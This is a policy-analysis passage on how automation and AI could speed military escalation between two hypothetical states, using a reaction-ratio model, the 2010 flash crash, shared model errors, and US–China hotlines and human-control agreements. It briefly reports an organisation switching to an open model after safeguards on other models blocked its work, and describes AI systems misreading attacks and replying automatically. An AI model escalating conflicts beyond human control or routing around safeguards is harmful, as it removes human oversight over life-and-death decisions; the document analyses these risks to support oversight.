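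A simpler model in the same tradition can describe an exchange of blows. Each act is *r* times as strong as the one before it, so if the first act has strength *s*, the *n*th reply has strength *srⁿ*. The table starts with an erroneous act of strength 10.

| Replies so far | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 62 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 383 |

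Every column starts with the same error. A small difference in how strongly the two sides answer determines whether that error fades to almost nothing or grows sixfold in ten replies.

If the two sides react differently, the product of their ratios determines whether the exchange grows or fades. Suppose Aster answers each action with 1.2 times its strength and Borea with 0.8 times. Every pair of replies then multiplies the strength by 0.96, so the exchange slowly fades. One government can therefore stop an escalation even when the other overreacts, provided its own ratio is low enough to keep the product below 1.

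Automation can change *r* in at least two ways. First, it can distort each side's estimate of the blow it is answering. Suppose both governments intend to answer each blow at 0.8 times its strength, but their software overestimates every blow by 50 per cent. Their real ratio is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so the exchange grows although both leaders believe they are winding it down. Better sensors could lower *r* by correcting overestimates that frightened people would have made.

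AI can also prolong an exchange by making replies automatic. If each government has a one-in-five chance of letting an act go unanswered, only 11 per cent of exchanges (0.8¹⁰) will reach a tenth reply. Software that always replies removes the chance that an exchange will end because a government lets an act pass.

Automation also shortens the exchange. Ten replies take ten days at one a day, but only 20 seconds at one every two seconds. The speed does no harm if *r* is 0.8, because the exchange still fades. If *r* is 1.2, leaders could cut the strength of the tenth reply from 62 to about 3.6 by stepping in after the third and bringing *r* down to 0.8. They may have time to do that in three days, but not in six seconds. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) lists faster escalation spirals among the ways existing AI could contribute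 to a nuclear war.

Real governments do not have a fixed *r*. It might fall as the stakes rise and leaders become frightened of what comes next, or it might rise. In the games behind CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt a pull to escalate once the conflict crossed a key threshold, although they expected little advantage from it. Those participants were people, so *r* may exceed 1 even without AI. There is also no agreed scale on which a cyberattack has a strength of 10 and an air raid 25. The model is useful for showing why the same malfunction could be trivial in one year and disastrous in another, but it cannot predict either outcome.

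### The flash crash of 2010

Writers who fear a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, often compare it to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. That day the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to more than 9 per cent below its previous close, and over half of the drop came in about five minutes. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, puts the losses at roughly $1 trillion.

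A large sale of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, started the worst of the fall. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. American regulators found that in one 14-second period these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the sudden loss within about half an hour. The essay attributes the fall mainly to the programs, but adds that investors worsened it by selling in alarm and says the definitive cause has still not been found.

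In the reaction model's terms, *r* was above 1 for a few minutes, and a very short pause brought it below 1. This is good evidence that programs which each follow a sensible rule can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but much weaker evidence that armed forces would do the same.

The exchange could force traders to pause because it ran the market, but no one has that authority over Aster and Borea. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, while a missile strike can't be undone. Low prices help a market correct itself by attracting buyers, but a weakened Borea might face further attacks.

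A flash war is also less likely than a flash crash because ships take hours or days to reach a new position, and even a missile usually takes minutes to reach its target. The comparison fits cyber operations best, because software can both attack and reply in seconds. In Jiang's example, a defensive system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

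After the crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty requiring similar breakers in military AI. Negotiators would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the variety of weapons in use. If this measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would suspend or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued.

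The essay raises the objection that an aggressor might reach its goals without triggering the pause. It suggests a measure that also captures subtler aggression, and rules that let defenders respond in proportion. An aggressor could also trigger the pause on purpose, for example just after seizing an island. And Aster would have to believe that Borea's weapons had stopped, at the moment when trust between the two was lowest.

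### If both sides use similar models

Rivals may come to rely on the same models, because models spread easily across borders. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate its break-in after safeguards on the American models it tried blocked the work. An army could download an open model too. Even models built separately by different companies learn from much of the same public text.

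It seems to be an open question whether shared errors add to each other or cancel out, and the answer probably depends on the error. Suppose both sides' models wrongly classify a flight near a nuclear base as routine. Aster sends the aircraft, Borea's model classifies the flight as routine, and the two mistakes cancel. Now suppose both models overstate the severity of hostile acts by 50 per cent, as in the earlier example. The exchange grows, because each side's response is 1.2 times as severe as the act it answers. If only Aster's model had this fault, Borea's responses would still be 0.8 times as severe as Aster's acts, and the exchange would fade.

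Shared errors also tend to happen at the same time. Suppose each country's warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 100. If the alarms are independent, at least one country has a false alarm on about 2 per cent of days, but both have one on the same day only about once in 27 years. If the same events trigger a shared fault in both systems, false alarms occur on only 1 per cent of days, but both countries have them together, three or four times a year.

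With these figures, the shared fault is worse if a double alarm is more than twice as dangerous as a single one, which it probably is. When only Aster has a false alarm, it may see Borean forces at rest. When both have one, each sees the other preparing for war, which appears to confirm the alarm.

### Measures between states

Governments have agreed on several ways to reduce these risks, but the measures aimed most directly at military AI are new, vague or still only proposals.

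| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US–Russian centres for exchanging notifications | Adopted in 1987 |
| US–China military hotline | Adopted in 2008; China has left calls unanswered |
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Agreed by Biden and Xi in 2024 |
| US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026; working details of the channel not public by mid-November |
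| Human involvement in major military actions | Agreed by Trump and Xi in November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary |
| Red lines for AI around nuclear command systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents | Proposed by Sisson and Jiang |
| Automatic pauses in AI-driven operations | Proposed |

A hotline may achieve little by itself, as the one between the American and Chinese militaries shows. Fortune (2023) reports that under the 2008 agreement, one capital asks the other for a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. Officials can talk immediately if both sides want to. A former American official recalled that the phone "just rang" during an incident in March 2009. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, explains that no one in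 the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline this slow could help after a boarding at sea but not during an exchange between automated systems.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) argued for a channel for AI incidents two years before the governments took up the idea. Official talks on AI lapsed after May 2024, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September they agreed to create the channel and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

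Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November the public still did not know who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. The governments would need to settle these questions before a crisis. If Aster reports only faults that it considers serious, and Borea expects to hear about all of them, Borea may take Aster's silence about a fault as evidence of an attack.

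A government also cannot use the channel to report an incident it doesn't know about. Al-Sayed compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1987 and which exchange messages about arms-control agreements. Governments sending those messages were reporting on their own weapons, but private companies hold the leading AI models, and American officials learned of some of this year's intrusions only when the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed therefore considers such a channel pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. Likewise, if the boarding of the Chinese ship had gone ahead, officers who did not know that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo could not have reported the error.

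After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the nuclear commitment of 2024, but like that commitment, it would not stop people from acting on a model's false report. It would therefore do more to prevent accidental escalation than inadvertent escalation.

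Sisson and Jiang's proposals are more specific. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use it to mean very different levels of autonomy. A government could use his proposed hotline to report that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The proposals came out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

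None of these measures limits which AI systems a military may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The agreements include no means of enforcement or verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the two governments should keep the talks modest and exchange technical practices without negotiating limits. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more ambitious and wants both an "AI red phone" and a definition, set by the two governments, of what security threat would be serious enough to make them slow frontier AI development.

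Binding limits would be hard to verify. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI. An inspector could count Aster's uncrewed boats, but Aster could change how much autonomy they have with a software update after the inspector leaves.
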